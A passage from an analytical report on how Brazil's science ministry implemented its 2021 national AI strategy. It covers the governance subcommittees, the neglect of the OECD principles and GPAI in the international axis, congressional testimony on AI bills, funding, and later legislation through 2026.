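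The drafters had time to mention GPAI in the strategy. Some of its footnotes show that they were still checking web pages in late January 2021, weeks after Brazil joined the partnership. They had another opportunity in July, before Pontes signed the new text on the 13th. Other Brazilian organisations were already talking about GPAI by then. On 8 July, Curado, of the industrial research funder Embrapii, presented slides to the lower house that listed GPAI among the activities of Embrapii's AI network, alongside the national strategy.

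The most likely explanation is that the ministry drafted the international section around the end of 2019 and never properly updated it. Many of its footnotes date from that December, and the figure of 42 countries would too. Another possibility is that Itamaraty mainly handled GPAI at first and the drafters did not see it as their responsibility. By about spring 2021, however, the ministry was nominating researchers to GPAI's working groups, so someone there knew that Brazil was a member.

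## What the ministry did about the commitments, and what critics said

The ministry began carrying out the strategy in May 2021, a month after publishing it, through a governance committee that brought in companies, research institutions and other public bodies. The fullest account of this work is the Comitê de Governança da EBIA's *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022), a progress report from the committee's secretariat. The report is dated December 2022, nine months after Pontes left office, but it stops at December 2021 and describes 2022 as the year ahead, so the secretariat probably wrote most of it around the start of 2022. It does not cover the last three months of Pontes's term.

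### A committee and nine subcommittees

The committee met four times in 2021. On 1 July it approved nine subcommittees, one for each axis of the strategy, and on 30 September it adopted its rules. The ministry kept the secretariat but asked outside organisations, including several trade associations, to coordinate the subcommittees.

| Axis | Coordinator | Meetings listed for 2021 |
|---|---|---|
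| Legislation, regulation and ethical use | ABES (software companies) | 2 |
| AI governance | CGI.br and NIC.br (internet governance) | 1 |
| International aspects | Assespro (IT companies) | None |
| Qualifications for a digital future | Brasscom (technology companies) | 5 |
| Workforce and training | CIMATEC (industrial research) | 4 |
| Research, innovation and entrepreneurship | ABIPTI (research institutes) | 12 |
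| Use in industry and services | ABDI (industrial development agency) | 2 |
| Use in government | ABRIA (AI association) | 1 |
| Public security | Transparência Brasil (transparency group) | 2 |

The number of meetings is only a rough guide to effort. The AI governance group produced a detailed plan after a single workshop. The education group met five times and listed many things to count, such as schools, courses and prizewinners, but set no targets for them. By December most groups had chosen priorities for 2022, but the secretariat recorded none of the 73 actions as complete.

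The public security group made some of the more concrete proposals. It wanted police forces to publish standard figures on their AI systems, including the cost, the number of people directly affected and how much of the data collected led to police action. Travellers at the bus station could then have seen how often the cameras helped police. But the group set no deadline, and the committee had no power to make state police forces publish anything.

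Eliana Emediato, who managed digital transformation at the ministry, told senators in July 2021 that outside participation would make the strategy easier to carry out (transcript of the Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2021). An obvious drawback was that ABES was coordinating the work on legislation while lobbying Congress about AI bills. In the ministry's defence, it also involved groups from outside business, including Transparência Brasil, which coordinated the work on policing, and several digital rights groups.

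### The international axis

The ministry gave the strategy's four international actions to a group coordinated by Assespro, with CPQD, a private research centre, as deputy coordinator. The monitoring report lists no meetings or participants for this group. It may have met without telling the secretariat, but the other eight groups all supplied at least the month of their meetings.

Assespro's plans were mostly about information and business contacts. It would support a mapping of the government's international AI assets, starting from Itamaraty's records, and organise an international seminar. It would also strengthen ties with two federations of technology companies, one worldwide and one Latin American, write an annual report, and help the other subcommittees. Of these plans, only the annual report and the help for other subcommittees were on the committee's list of priorities for 2022.

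None of these plans mentions the OECD principles, the G20 principles or GPAI. A trade federation was a sensible choice for promoting exports, but it could not represent Brazil at the OECD or fill the country's seat on GPAI's council. The ministry and Itamaraty may have handled relations with these bodies outside the committee, as the ministry seems to have done when it nominated experts to GPAI.

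Two of the commitments appear elsewhere in the monitoring report. The ethics subcommittee listed the OECD's AI work and GPAI among the initiatives it was following, and a plan for research free of bias, coordinated by CPQD, states that Brazil had accepted the OECD principles and joined GPAI. CPQD's innovation director, Paulo Curado, also headed the ministry's AI research network with Embrapii. *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 021/2020 Inteligência Artificial*, a set of slides by Curado, lists the OECD and G20 principles and GPAI. People at CPQD clearly knew about the commitments, but they cited them in the research plan and not in the international one.

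### The planned AI observatory

The AI governance group came closer to following the OECD's recommendation on international co-operation. Its priority was an observatory that would track the use of AI in business, farming, schools, health care, courts and government. The observatory would also track research, jobs and regulation, and connect with the OECD's AI observatory and a UNESCO centre in Slovenia.

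CGI.br, the internet steering committee, was to run the project, using its existing technology surveys, official statistics and data collected automatically from websites. Because of its role in the strategy, the committee had already created an eight-member working group on AI governance that August (CGI.br, 2021).

Brazil would have benefited from better figures than those in the monitoring report. The report counts 17,800 AI publications from Brazilian institutions since 2013, but puts the peak at just over 1,400 in a single year. Nine years at that peak would give only about 13,000. The secretariat warned that the data were incomplete and that it was mainly testing a method. The observatory was still only planned in December 2021.

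### What the ministry told Congress

Meanwhile, Congress was considering several AI bills. The main one in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, was bill 21/2020, which deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced in February 2020. By July 2021 the Chamber was treating it as urgent, so it could go straight to a vote of the full house.

Bill 21/2020 drew heavily on the OECD text. Its justification cites the OECD principles and Brazil's acceptance of them, according to the labour judge Krost in *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*. The original version defined an AI system much as the OECD did, and its six principles were close to the OECD's five, with non-discrimination listed separately. It also turned some of the principles into rights. People affected by a system could ask who was responsible for it and what criteria it used, subject to trade secrets, and could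 defend those rights in court.

Gontijo represented the ministry at the Chamber's hearing on the bill on 8 July 2021 and presented AI policy mainly as a matter of funding and development. His slides set out the strategy's aims, including responsible AI, and then described research centres, training schemes, support for start-ups and an AI platform for agriculture. The text of the slides did not mention the bill, the OECD, the G20 or GPAI, though he may have discussed them aloud. A research ministry will naturally talk about research, but Curado's slides for the same hearing included all three international commitments.

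Eight days later the ministry was much more direct about regulation. The Senate was debating another bill, 872/2021, originally meant to bring international guidelines, especially the OECD's and the Montreal Declaration's, into Brazilian law. Henrique Miguel, the acting director of Gontijo's department, told senators that Brazil needed AI regulation that went further than the LGPD, the data protection law. He added that the ministry would revise its strategy once a law was in place.

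Pontes had signed the July version of the strategy, with its warnings about regulating too early, three days before. Miguel may have been partly telling senators what they wanted to hear, but he also called the legal framework fundamental to the strategy. Neither he nor Emediato mentioned the OECD in their opening remarks. Jackline Conca, from the Economy Ministry, reminded the senators that Brazil had adhered to the Recommendation in May 2019.

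The Chamber passed bill 21/2020 on 29 September 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The version it passed was weaker than the original, replacing a ban on using AI for discriminatory purposes with language about mitigating the possibility of such use.

### Are principles enough?

Critics had been asking since before the strategy came out whether Brazil was relying too much on principles. At a September 2020 workshop on the strategy's international side, Mariana Canto of the research institute IP.rec said that plenty of ethical principles already existed and asked whether they could suffice without comprehensive regulation. But she thought it was too early for an AI law and pointed out that the LGPD offered some protection, according to the Fórum da Internet no Brasil's *Relatório do workshop “Aspectos internacionais para a Estratégia Brasileira de IA”*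 (2020). Another speaker, the law professor Cláudio Lucena, considered AI too broad for a single law and preferred specific rules in existing laws.

At the Chamber's hearing in July 2021, Gustavo Rodrigues of the internet research institute IRIS described an "abyss" between lists of ethical principles and the discriminatory use of AI, and asked for rights and obligations. Some business groups wanted far less regulation, according to ABES's account of the hearing. A representative of the IT federation Fenainfo opposed any regulation, arguing that the LGPD and consumer law already dealt with many of the problems. Assespro's president wanted Congress to regulate only the use of AI, not research and development.

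Fábio Cozman, who directed an AI centre at the University of São Paulo, had a better argument for waiting. He noted that the European Union expected to spend two or three years discussing its own proposal, and that experts still had trouble defining some of the terms. These were good reasons not to rush a law through under an urgency procedure, but they did not justify going without one indefinitely, particularly in policing, where the LGPD left a gap.

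Bill 21/2020, which would turn the principles into law, did not satisfy the critics either. Krost feared that it was so abstract that it would amount to a recommendation. Data Privacy Brasil objected in its *Nota Técnica* (2021) that the bill relied on principles with little binding force. Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) made a similar point in IRIS's submission to the Senate, *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, and added that the bill did not state the consequences of breaking the principles. FGV (2022), a Brazilian university and think tank, also noted that the original bill had no penalties.

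Waldemar Ortunho, the head of the data protection authority, made the most convincing case for a law based on principles. He told the Senate that such a law could accommodate new technology and would be less likely to go out of date. But he also wanted stricter treatment of riskier uses and a supervisory body, because no law could settle every detail in advance. In *Regulação de IA no Brasil*, slides for a Chamber hearing that August, Corrêa (2021) also proposed regulation based on risk, with the OECD guidelines as a starting point. This seems the right way to use the OECD text. It gives legislators decent aims and definitions, but they still have to decide who enforces them and what happens to anyone who ignores them.

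### Targets and money

At the 2020 workshop, Emediato said the ministry had yet to define the strategy's targets and how it would implement them. In 2021 the subcommittee on government proposed replacing the finished strategy's only dated target, for AI in 12 federal services, with a general aim to encourage AI in public administration. The subcommittee's draft indicators had "XX" in place of the number of services, the rate of growth and the number of training courses.

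The target of 12 services also appeared in the government's digital strategy, as an Economy Ministry official told the Senate. That strategy had the force of a presidential decree, so dropping the target from the AI strategy would not have cancelled it. But the subcommittees had no other dated targets, so nobody could tell whether the ministry was behind schedule.

The strategy had no budget of its own, although the ministry was funding AI research. Gontijo's slides list R$40 million over five years for up to eight research centres, or R$1 million a year for each, and R$11 million for up to 100 start-ups. They also list R$140 million in expected investment through the Embrapii network. A week later, Emediato put that network's projects at R$215 million.

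These programmes fit the OECD's recommendation on research, but they are weak evidence that the OECD commitment made a difference. The start-up programme began in 2020, before the strategy, and a science ministry would probably have funded AI research anyway.

The OECD's 2020 reviews of Brazil's digital policies cannot settle whether the strategy was adequate, because they came out six months before it did.

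### The OECD or Latin America?

The organisers of the 2020 workshop argued that Brazil needed to cooperate with its Latin American neighbours even if it joined the OECD, because the region's countries shared problems, such as poor infrastructure and limited internet access, that Europe, China and the United States did not. They wanted these countries to work together on research, education and investment.

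Brazil could have combined the two aims more easily than this suggests, by using the OECD principles as a basis for regional work. Canto named Chile, Argentina, Uruguay and Mexico as countries Brazil should talk to, and all of them except Uruguay had accepted the principles. The strategy called for more cooperation through Mercosur, but the organisers' criticism holds up well on this point, because the only specifically Latin American step in the international axis's plans was Assespro's contact with a federation of technology companies.

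### UNESCO and the later change of course

In November 2021 UNESCO's general conference adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence after two years of discussion. It contains values and principles, policy actions for putting them into practice, and ways to monitor and evaluate the results, according to Computação Brasil (2022), a computing magazine. Itamaraty had told the ethics subcommittee that the text was coming, and the monitoring report lists it with the OECD principles and GPAI among Brazil's international commitments. The Recommendation came too late to influence the strategy, and there is no sign that it changed the ministry's plans before Pontes left four months later.

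Brazil has since moved towards larger public investment and a more detailed law. In July 2024 Lula's government presented a national AI plan with about R$23 billion in planned investment up to 2028. A Senate commission of jurists had worked on a replacement for bill 21/2020 and two other bills (Senado Federal, *Relatório Final*). On 10 December 2024 senators passed bill 2338/2023, which regulates AI according to risk, and bill 21/2020 lapsed. The Chamber held 12 hearings on the new bill between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he had an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The deputy in charge of the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had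 also not finished his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). The bill, which would also make AI developers pay copyright holders, was still in the Chamber in early November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).
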